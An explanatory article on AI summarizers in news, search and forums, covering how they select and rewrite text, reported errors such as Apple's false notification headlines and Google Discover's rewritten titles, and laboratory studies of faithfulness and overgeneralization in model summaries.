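# Automated Summarizers as Editors of News and Online Discussion

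## What automated summarizers do and where readers meet them

An automated summarizer is software that condenses one or more texts into a shorter one and shows it to readers. The source may be a news article, a forum post or several hundred comments under a hashtag. Summarizers today are usually large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce new text. Companies have built them into phones, search engines, web browsers and discussion sites. Amazon began testing generated overviews of its customer reviews in the summer of 2023, as Wang, Goyal and colleagues recount in *First Impressions* (2026).

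Anyone who condenses a text has to decide what to keep and how to word it. At a newspaper, an editor makes those decisions, and readers can usually find out who the editor is. In an automated summarizer, those decisions are spread across several stages, and readers see only the final output.

### The stages of a summarizer

The process starts with gathering texts. A summary button in a browser uses the article on the screen, a discussion site uses a thread or every post with a given hashtag, and a search engine uses an index of the web. The search engine's rules about which pages qualify limit what can appear in a summary. Google explains in its guide for website owners that its generated answers can draw on a page only if the page is in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a search result.

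In the sampling step, a system picks which posts or pages to summarize. At Google, a language model first turns the user's question into several related queries. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might generate queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. Google's ranking systems retrieve pages for these queries, and the model writes its answer from those pages. The user may therefore get advice on herbicides without having searched for them.

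Summarizers on social platforms may use only a small fraction of the available posts. The Chinese platform Weibo generates summaries for trending hashtags. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* reports that the summaries for 2,421 hashtags drew on 22,172 posts, about one in 29 of the 644,485 that the researchers collected for the same hashtags over a week. Some of the other posts probably appeared too late for the system to use. Readers cannot tell from a summary how the omitted posts differed from the chosen ones. Summarizing a single article requires no sampling, which is one reason that findings about one kind of product may not apply to the other.

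In the writing step, the system composes the summary from the texts it picked, in one of two ways. An extractive summary copies sentences or whole posts unchanged. The software typically scores each text for how informative it seems, then takes the highest scorers. Much research on Twitter used this method, and *EquiSumm* (2026), a paper on gender bias in such systems, still describes the product as an overview of opinion through a small number of tweets. An abstractive summary consists of new sentences, and large language models normally produce this kind.

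An extractive summary cannot misquote anyone, but it can quote five supporters of a plan and no opponent, or copy a sentence without the one that qualified it. An abstractive summary can merge forty similar comments into a single line, which an extractive summary cannot do, but merging and paraphrasing can also change what the source said. Some products combine both, placing a generated overview above a selection of real comments.

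Language models learned partly from Reddit how to write summaries that people like. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They trained one model to predict those choices, then used its predictions as the reward in training another model to summarize. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard part of training chatbots.

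The last stage is display, which covers where the summary appears on the page, how it is labeled and whether it links to its sources. These choices vary widely. Amazon's overview appears with the reviews, begins with "Customers say" and ends with a note that it was generated from the text of the reviews. At the end of 2024, Weibo users had to scroll down to a collapsed box and click through to a new page to read the whole summary. Google puts its answer above the search results.

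A summary's placement matters because of anchoring, the tendency to rely on the first information one sees when forming a judgment. In an experiment with 278 participants, Wang and colleagues found that summaries of product reviews swayed people more when placed before the reviews than after them. A company may therefore change a summary's effect by moving it from the bottom of a page to the top, even if the wording stays the same.

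### One thread, two summaries

A small invented case can illustrate most of the terms researchers use to judge summaries. A local news site reports a plan to close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays, and eight readers comment. Six are in favour. Two of them are parents who want a safer walk to the library, two are residents who want less noise, one owns a café and writes that her takings rose during last summer's trial, and one approves as long as the buses still run. The other two are against the plan. A woman writes that her father, who uses a wheelchair, will struggle to reach the pharmacy if nobody can drive him to the door, and the pharmacist fears the same for his older customers.

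Here are two possible summaries.

> **Summary A.** Most commenters welcome car-free Saturdays on Mill Street. Parents expect a safer walk to the library, and a café owner says her takings rose during last summer's trial.

> **Summary B.** Commenters are split over car-free Saturdays on Mill Street. Some look forward to less noise, while others warn that disabled and older customers will struggle to reach the pharmacy.

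Neither contains a false statement, but someone who reads only A will think the plan is popular and harmless, while a reader of only B will think it is contested and possibly cruel.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source text supports the claims in a summary, whether or not the source is right. Both summaries are faithful. If the café owner has misremembered her takings, A repeats her mistake but is still faithful to the thread. A claim is unsupported if the source text contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information to check it. "The café lost money during the trial" contradicts the thread, while "The council will vote in May" may be true but can't be checked against the eight comments.

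Researchers who score faithfulness distinguish between these. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit, a systematic outside test of a product as the public uses it. A model judge, which is a language model used in place of a human rater, split each summary into sentences and labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The summary's score was the share of its sentences that were supported. A and B would both get full marks on a measure like this, so it cannot show how they differ.

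Coverage, the share of the source's points or viewpoints that appear in the summary, comes closer. The result depends on whether one counts points or viewpoints. Each summary includes two of the thread's five points (safety, noise, trade, buses and the pharmacy), but B includes both sides of the debate and A only one. B therefore scores higher on viewpoints, although it is the one that misstates the balance of opinion.

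B gives the objection too much salience, which is a point's prominence in a text, judged by its place, space and emphasis. Only a quarter of the commenters raise the objection, but it takes up 14 of the 20 words in B's second sentence and comes last, where readers are likely to remember it. Together with the word "split", this creates false balance, the impression that two sides are evenly matched when they are not. The risk extends beyond invented threads. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on social media discussions in which generated summaries led people to mistake polarized threads for balanced ones.

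Framing is the selection and wording that suggest how to understand an event or opinion. A presents the closure as a matter of families and trade, while B presents it as a matter of quiet for some and hardship for others. An editor could reasonably defend B's emphasis, since a wheelchair user's access to medicine may deserve more space than a headcount would give it. Checking for false statements cannot settle whether that emphasis is right.

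### Where readers meet them

On some forums, an automated account comments under each new post with a summary, usually a sentence giving the main argument and then a list of key points. Discourse, which makes forum software, has built summarization into its product and offers summaries at the top and bottom of a discussion. Forum owners can have the software produce them only on request or prepare them in the background. According to a reply in *Using the Discourse AI plugin*, some customers' sites show a summary above every topic.

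Social platforms summarize whole topics. On X, formerly Twitter, the chatbot Grok uses users' posts to write a headline and an explanatory paragraph for a breaking story. These replaced the trending section for paying users in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk's Attempt at AI-Generated News*. Weibo's hashtag summaries date from the same year. Reddit's newest summarizer gathers scattered comments about a product into one review page. Readers can click on any comment to open the original discussion, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit tests AI-compiled product reviews*. The feature initially covers about 10,000 products in the United States, and businesses cannot pay to be included, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews*.

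Phones summarize notifications. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes summaries of long or stacked notifications, which the owner can turn on for each app. For a news app, a single sentence may have to summarize several unrelated stories. Apple withdrew the feature from news apps for some months in 2025 after it produced misleading headlines.

Readers also meet automated summaries in news aggregators, which collect articles from many publishers into one feed. Google lists both Search and Discover, its article feed, as products with generative features. The best-known form in Search is the AI Overview, a generated answer above the results. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes it as a snapshot with links for further reading. Users cannot turn it off, but after each search they can choose a filter that shows only plain web links.

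Finally, the browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet let readers ask for a summary of an article without leaving the page.

### The comparison with an editor

Xia and colleagues call these browsers "editorial intermediaries", and the description fits most of the systems above. The editor of a newspaper's letters page picks a dozen letters from several hundred, cuts them, orders them and writes a headline for the page. A hashtag summary involves the same four decisions. The sampling step determines which posts are included, and the writing step determines the cuts, the order and often the headline.

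On X, software took over a job that people used to do. Twitter staff once chose authoritative posts about the day's news for a feature called Moments, which closed in 2022. Gadgetblog's *X is using Grok to publish AI-generated news summaries* notes that Grok's summaries closely resemble it. However, the standard for selecting posts seems to have changed from authority to popularity, since Columbia Journalism Review describes the summaries as drawing on popular posts.

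Automated summaries often lack what readers need to hold an editor to account, such as the name of a person responsible for the text. The label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which 9to5Mac found on news notifications in a test version of Apple's software, identifies only a product. Discourse goes a little further by showing the date of each summary and the model that produced it, so readers can at least see whether the summary predates the latest replies.

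A newspaper may publish its policy on, for example, how much room to give a minority view. A summarizer's instructions and scoring rules act as a similar policy, since they favour some texts over others, but readers seldom see them and usually get a disclaimer instead. The one on Grok's stories read "Grok can make mistakes, verify its outputs", which leaves the checking to the reader.

Corrections are the third gap. Google lets users mark an AI Overview as bad and choose a category for the problem. Apple added a way to report a concern when it began testing news summaries again in July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Both tools send complaints to the company, but neither informs the people who read the original error, as an editor does by printing a correction.

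The comparison has limits, and two of them favour the software. Readers of a thread summary can usually scroll down and find all eight comments on Mill Street, whereas newspaper readers cannot see the letters that the editor threw away. Search answers and Reddit's review pages also link to their sources. How much this helps depends on how many people follow the links, but it still gives readers a way to check the summary that print never offered.

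Human editors distort the news too. Xia and colleagues ran a clickbait classifier, which also covered sensational writing and misleading titles, over 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and the browsers' summaries of them. Of the articles that used such tactics, 86.6% had summaries free of them. The summaries introduced these tactics for 0.2% of the other articles. Their model judge also classed about two in five of the articles as leaning left or right, but the researchers had deliberately included five left-leaning and five right-leaning outlets, so that share is weak evidence about American news in general. Still, because articles can be slanted themselves, it is fair to compare a summary with the article or headline that people would otherwise have read, including any slant.

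Another difference, however, is that newspapers have different editors, so a reader who distrusts one can buy another paper. When someone reads 15 outlets through one browser's summary button, the same software cuts and rewords all of them, and its tendencies, good or bad, affect every story.

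## Reported failures and what the companies changed

### Apple's news notifications

In December 2024, the week Apple brought its AI features to the United Kingdom, some iPhone owners saw a BBC News notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple's software wrote the line while condensing several BBC alerts into one message. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* shows that two more items followed it, about a Syrian mother and a police raid in South Korea.

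The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment, according to Class FM's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, which republished the BBC's story. heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* points out that the wording of the BBC's original alert is unclear, so outsiders can't tell which words the model misread.

In a second error, Apple summarized a New York Times alert about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, as "Netanyahu arrested". The summary left out the warrant, so it described an arrest that had not happened. The journalist Ken Schwencke spotted the error, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded it on his blog.

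More false summaries appeared in January 2025. One Friday, BBC News users saw a summary that read "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" before Littler, a darts player, had played the final. Within hours, some BBC Sport users saw another that falsely said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Littler did win that evening, but the summary was still unfaithful because no alert sent before the final could have supported it.

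The BBC's editors could not catch these errors because the summarizer ran after they had finished their work, though the summaries still appeared beside the BBC's name and logo. Willison (2024) understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries, and he concluded that nobody should let a language model write headlines without human review. Review would have been nearly impossible for this product, because the text depends on which alerts are waiting on one person's phone, and neither the BBC nor Apple sees it before the owner does.

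Within days of the Mangione summary, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple disabled it for news apps about a month after the BBC's complaint. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple promised improvements in a later update. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was no risk of a false headline, a standard that newsrooms don't meet either.

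In version 18.3 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, Apple turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics, added a warning to expect mistakes, and let users turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* lists these changes.

News summaries came back in iOS 26, first in test versions in July 2025 and then for everyone that autumn. iOS now prompted owners to choose separately whether to turn on summaries for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Anyone who turned on the news category saw a warning in red that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back*. Each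 news summary also carried a caption naming Apple Intelligence as its author.

It is less clear whether the summaries themselves had improved. Apple appears to have changed the underlying models, but 9to5Mac found the company not "particularly forthcoming" about how. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* had already described odd results from the test version, some funny and some confusing. The visible changes make readers less likely to blame the BBC for Apple's sentence and give people a choice, but a reader who sees "Netanyahu arrested" in italics still has to open the app to learn that it is wrong.

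The feature remains available in late 2026. Apple released iOS 27 in September with what iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) calls the next generation of Apple Intelligence, so errors from 2024 are poor evidence about today's software. In its current guide, Apple mentions no exclusion for news apps and doesn't repeat the warning about changed headlines. It also describes a setting that lets the phone select the most important notifications and move them to the top of the stack. This affects which notifications owners notice, and those who never scroll down see no false sentence that would alert them to a poor selection.

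### Headlines on Google Discover

In December 2025 the technology news site The Verge found that Discover, Google's article feed, was replacing headlines by The Verge's writers and its competitors with AI-generated ones of about four words. The publisher's name stayed next to the new headline. Readers saw a notice that something was "Generated with AI" only after tapping "See more", and the notice didn't specify which part was generated, according to The Verge's *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*.

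These errors are easier to examine than Apple's because the source texts are public. Android Authority and The Decoder showed several originals next to their replacements. The drone example comes from a later report.

| What the article reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
| Valve's Steam Machine looks like a games console but buyers shouldn't expect a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
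| One AMD graphics card outsold a whole Nvidia series at one German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |
| Buyers hoping for faster charging from a 25-watt Qi2 charger should get the slower model | "Qi2 slows down older Pixels" |
| Players of the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* found a trick involving child characters | "BG3 players exploit children" |
| The opposite of a reversal of the US ban on foreign drones | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |

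Only some of these headlines are plainly false. The article about the Steam Machine gave no price, so that headline contradicts its source. The AMD headline omits that its claim was true of only one card at one shop. "BG3 players exploit children" is arguably accurate to readers who know that BG3 is a game, but appalling to anyone who doesn't. A check for unsupported claims would probably catch the Steam Machine headline, might catch the AMD one and could easily miss the BG3 one.

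Very short headlines make such errors more likely, because the words that limit a claim are often the easiest to cut. Human headline writers face the same pressure, but they usually know what the story is about, and their own publication takes the blame for a bad headline. The Decoder also notes that Google's rules for Discover tell publishers to avoid clickbait, which several of the replacements resemble.

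Google first said that The Verge had seen "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users". The Verge's *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* reports that by January 2026 the company was calling the headlines a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". The false drone headline, which cited and linked to a PCMag article, appeared that month. Satisfaction is a weak defense against this complaint, because readers who never open the article may be satisfied with a headline that misstates it.

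Google also says the text is a title for a "trending topic", not for any one article. Columbia Journalism Review objects that these titles look like headlines and often link to a single story. Android Authority also worried in its January report that readers would blame publishers for words the publishers never wrote. Apple had withdrawn its summaries for months over that problem, but Google responded by making its experiment permanent.

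### Jokes on X and a refusal at Wikipedia

Grok's trending stories on X failed in another way, because their sources were users' posts. In April 2024 Grok produced a headline accusing the basketball player Klay Thompson of a vandalism spree with bricks. Thompson had just missed every shot he took in a game, and fans were joking about his "bricks," slang for badly missed shots. Many posts did mention Thompson and bricks, so comparing the headline with them word by word might not have exposed the mistake to someone who didn't recognize the joke.

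In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced a trial of generated summaries above articles on the encyclopedia's mobile site. Volunteer editors objected in large numbers before any notable error occurred, many of them fearing for Wikipedia's reputation as a reliable source. Articles already open with a summary that volunteers write and anyone can correct. The foundation paused the trial and said it had no plans to introduce summaries without editors' involvement.

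The episode therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the summaries would have been, but it helps explain why complaints succeed in some places and fail in others. Wikipedia depends on the people who objected, since they write its articles for free. Apple acted on the BBC's complaints only after about a month and several embarrassing errors, and Google has so far not acted on complaints from the publishers in Discover.

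### Narrative flattening in public records

Each failure so far involves an identifiable sentence. Katryna Peart, who tests AI systems on local government documents, describes a kind that is harder to catch. In what she calls "narrative flattening", a summary makes contested decisions look like consensus and leaves out dissent. *Narrative Flattening* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes her account at length.

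The Mill Street plan can illustrate her point. Suppose the council's minutes record that the plan passed by five votes to four, after the pharmacist and the wheelchair user's daughter spoke against it, and a summary reads "The council approved car-free Saturdays after hearing from residents." The summary is accurate, but a resident who reads it a year later, wondering whether to ask for a review, would not know that the plan passed by a single vote.

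Peart gave four systems (Gemini, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude) the Somerset Council Plan for 2023–2027, which an English council wrote after five authorities merged into one. The plan is full of hopes, such as to "strive to develop an inclusive culture", with no targets or dates. All four systems turned these hopes into bulleted lists of commitments. By Peart's account, Copilot joined fragments of three passages into a commitment to "co-design" with communities and "fair access" to services, though neither phrase appears in the plan.

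She also asked how Somerset compared with other councils. The plan describes no others, so the right answer was that it didn't contain this information. Copilot instead answered that rural inequality gets less attention in many urban authorities, and ChatGPT contrasted Somerset with "more fragmented models". An earlier test on a commemorative report from Newark, New Jersey, had a similar result. Peart asked for a comparison with similar programs in the region, using only the document, which also lacked the information. ChatGPT compared the program with "typical county-level commemorations", a category it had invented.

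These are ordinary unsupported claims that a reader could find by checking the document. They are good evidence that a smooth, official-sounding summary can contain things its source lacks. They are weaker evidence for Peart's larger claim, because none of the quoted examples shows a summary reporting agreement where the minutes record a particular dispute. In one example, the summary even reports conflict. ChatGPT described "main tensions" in Somerset's reorganization, and Peart objects that the word "tensions" never appears in the plan. That alone doesn't make the description wrong, since a fair summary can use words that its source doesn't.

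Peart thinks the type of document predicts the error. In her tests, systems uncritically repeated the self-praise in celebratory reports. They softened documents meant to hold an institution to account, adding a balance that their writers had rejected. They also added history and comparisons to a planning document's vague promises about inclusion. These hypotheses are useful, but they rest on three documents. The second pattern, false balance, would matter most if it held up, because a city's admission of fault especially should not sound even-handed when summarized.

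Automated summaries of civic records may often flatten events, but they can also exaggerate them. A writer at Detroit One Million searched Google for Betty Lyons, a retired resident known for scolding the mayor at council meetings. The first result was a software-generated story from the site Citizen Portal. According to its headline, a council meeting had erupted over disrespectful remarks aimed at Lyons. The writer describes the event as a trivial exchange that led two council members to argue over what people may say during public comment.

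### How much a case report can prove

A single case shows that a failure is possible, and a well-documented one also shows how it happened. Apple's summaries appeared after the last human check, Google's headlines left out words that limited a claim, and Grok presented jokes as news. A company that knows how a failure happens can do something about it, even if it doesn't know how often it occurs.

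Case reports can't show how often summaries are false, because nobody outside the company knows how many it produced. If a phone maker's software writes ten million news summaries a day, an error rate of one in a hundred would produce 100,000 false summaries daily, while a rate of one in a million would produce ten. Either rate could produce the handful of screenshots that reached the press in the winter of 2024–25. Apple had not disclosed how many complaints it received, and that count would have left out users who believed the false summaries. Estimating the rate requires an audit that checks a sample chosen in advance and counts accurate summaries as well as false ones.

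The cases that reach the press are also unrepresentative. A false report that a murder suspect has shot himself is easy to recognize, makes a good screenshot and embarrasses a broadcaster with a press office. Omissions get less coverage, partly because readers can notice one only if they already know the source, and people who know the source seldom need the summary.

Some faults become visible only when many summaries are compared. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model on Apple's devices with 200 generated news stories. Its summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. An iPhone owner who read one of those summaries would have had no error to report, since a mention of someone's ethnicity may be accurate. The stories were artificial, and Apple has since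 released a new generation of its software.

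## Laboratory tests of whether summaries stay true to the source

In a laboratory test, researchers give models a fixed set of texts and check every summary, so they can calculate error rates, which case reports can't provide. However, the tests usually cover a model without the rest of the product, and the texts may be easier or harder than those the product summarizes for the public.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

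The usual method, which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, describe as a standard recipe, begins by splitting a text into single claims that can each be checked alone. A person or a model judge then labels each claim supported, contradicted or not verifiable, and the score is the supported share:

> faithfulness = supported ÷ (supported + contradicted + not verifiable)

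Suppose a model condenses the eight comments on the Mill Street plan like this:

> Six of the eight commenters back car-free Saturdays, none of them with conditions. Parents expect a safer walk to the library. A café owner says her takings rose during last summer's six-week trial.

The summary contains five claims.

| Claim | What the thread contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the eight commenters back the plan | Six comments in favour | Supported |
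| None of the six sets a condition | One supporter wants the buses to keep running | Contradicted |
| Parents expect a safer walk to the library | Two parents write this | Supported |
| A café owner says her takings rose during last summer's trial | She writes this | Supported |
| The trial lasted six weeks | No comment gives its length | Not verifiable |

The score is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1), or 60%.

The result depends on the unit that researchers count. Xia and colleagues labeled whole sentences in their audit of browsers. By that method, a strict judge would give the example summary one out of three, because only its middle sentence is free of errors. Other tests pass or fail the whole summary, and this one would fail. A "10% error rate" can therefore mean one bad claim in ten or one bad summary in ten, and the first is much worse if each summary makes many claims.

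The formula also weights every claim equally. If the model added five true but trivial claims, such as "Mill Street has a café," the score would rise to 80% even though both errors remained.

### Kinds of error

The six-week trial is an invented detail, which is what people usually mean by hallucination. Other errors distort something the source contains.

One of these is wrong attribution, as when a summary contains the line "Traders say takings rose during the trial" but only one café owner said so. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) splits the checking of summaries into short questions for a model judge. One question is how well a summary keeps claims tied to particular people or studies without generalizing to a broader consensus.

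A summary of a discussion can also merge two speakers into one, as in "The pharmacist fears that his father, who uses a wheelchair, will struggle to reach the shop." The thread contains a worried pharmacist and a father in a wheelchair, but he is a different commenter's father. This error can be easy to miss in a quick comparison because each half of the sentence has a match in the thread.

Summaries can lose a hedge, a word such as "may" or "suggests" that limits how certain a claim is. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a radiology report that listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased the sentence and named the lung disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might stop looking for other causes. Losing a negation removes less text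 but does more damage because it reverses the claim, as when "the trial did not reduce noise" becomes "the trial reduced noise."

Finally, a summary can turn a specific finding into a general claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) quote the abstract of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

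### Results for single articles

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported claims, has ranked models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. Its first test used 1,000 texts. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top, and in November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology. Vectara instructs models to use only the information in the article and to keep the summary under a fifth of the article's length. Its detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary below 0.5 fails.

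Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, failing on 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model that Google had just released, failed on 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each failed on more than 10%. Skill at reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. Failure rates were higher for long and technical articles, so the overall rates probably overstate the risk for a short news story. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

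*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five later models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The five datasets included very long documents, groups of related documents and texts in 24 languages. For each source, three crowd workers ranked the human summary and the five generated ones without knowing which was which. The human summary ranked above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

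The workers also rated each summary from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, which asked people only for an overall preference, often found models as good as human writers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the overall rankings in their own experiment favored the human writers.

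The researchers also ran four automatic methods that split summaries into claims and checked them against outside sources. These methods measure whether a claim is true, not whether the source text supports it. Human summaries scored higher on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. When the researchers checked claims against the source text alone, human summaries fell below the models' average on one dataset, which consists of news summaries of scientific papers. The human writers had added background that the papers did not contain, such as explanations of technical terms. Such additions lower a strict faithfulness score even when they are correct.

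### Results for many documents

A system that summarizes many documents has to convey how strong the evidence is as a whole, even when the documents disagree. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They looked for "smoothing", meaning conclusions more decisive than the cited documents justify.

The researchers first extracted each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, while another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then compared the conclusion with the evidence from both and scored its smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table shows the results for one of their four question sets, which contained 65 questions about AI research.

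| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These recent systems were tested in the autumn of 2026, and even the best overstated more than a quarter of its conclusions. Outright fabrication was rare, and for most systems no more than 1% of conclusions received a score of 5, which includes pure invention.

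Some of the smoothing arose because the systems had not opened most of their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on short search extracts, which would rarely include a limitation mentioned halfway through a paper. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced it much less.

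A research report is much longer than an AI Overview, so these percentages don't apply to search answers, although a search answer written from extracts could have the same weakness. None of these tests used comment threads, so they didn't measure how often summaries merge speakers.

### Overgeneralized summaries of science

In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in April 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee examined a single kind of error. They used ten models to produce 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The oldest models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, and the newest, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

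Two coders marked each text as broad if it described a result as true of a whole category of people or things ("parental warmth is protective"), put it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. The researchers then compared each summary with its original. They checked whether the original had made the broader claim, not whether the claim was true.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many of the summaries did, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

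| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Every model here except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test this explanation. A third prompt, which told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

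The researchers recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. With the simple request, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions for 40 of the 100 medical abstracts, twice as many as the abstracts contained. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but that is not evidence that there was none, so the recommendation has weaker support than it seems to.

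Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 medical articles with human-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarize research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a broad conclusion. Summaries by a university press office, which has reason to make its research sound important, might have done less well against the models' summaries.

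The study reports an odds ratio of 39 for Llama 3.3 against the original abstracts, and describes broad conclusions as "39 times" more likely in the model's summaries. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) also repeated the figure as a likelihood. For medical abstracts, the counts are 89 for the summaries and 20 for the originals, so broad conclusions were about four and a half times as common in the summaries. Odds ratios greatly exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is frequent.

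The coding also treats small and large changes alike. It counted Llama's description of a drug as "effective and safe" as an overgeneralization, but also DeepSeek's change from "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower risk of cancer to "is associated with". That change of tense would mislead few readers. The study is good evidence that models habitually broaden scientific claims, but the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably well below the share it counted as overgeneralized.

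### Newer models and lost hedges

The study closest to a follow-up on newer models, by Belem and colleagues, measured certainty rather than breadth. They asked models to rewrite single sentences reporting scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and a model judge compared the certainty of each version with the original. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Journalists' sentences about the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, though the journalists weren't following the same instructions.

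Gemini made findings sound more certain in half of all cases and Claude in about a third. GPT-5.4 did so in only 15%, and more often made them sound less certain. In tasks on 500 whole abstracts, including summarizing them, five mostly smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims. All five raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This is the same direction of error that Peters and Chin-Yee found, but the whole-abstract scoring had not been fully checked against human judgments.

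The two studies disagree about remedies. Belem and colleagues found that an instruction against unsupported content reduced changes in certainty. Combined with instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, it cut them from 64% to 42% in the news task. They also got worse results at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralization at that setting and recommended it. The studies used different models and measured different things, so they could both be right, but neither lowering the temperature nor asking for accuracy is a dependable fix.

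The cause is also uncertain. *Generics in science communication* (2026) tested whether people and models interpret broad scientific statements differently. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated such statements higher than either laypeople or scientists did on questions such as how credible they were and how widely they applied. A model that treats broad and careful claims as nearly equivalent may be less likely to keep the careful wording in a summary. This is a conjecture, because the experiment tested only ratings, not summaries.

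### How far raters and model judges agree

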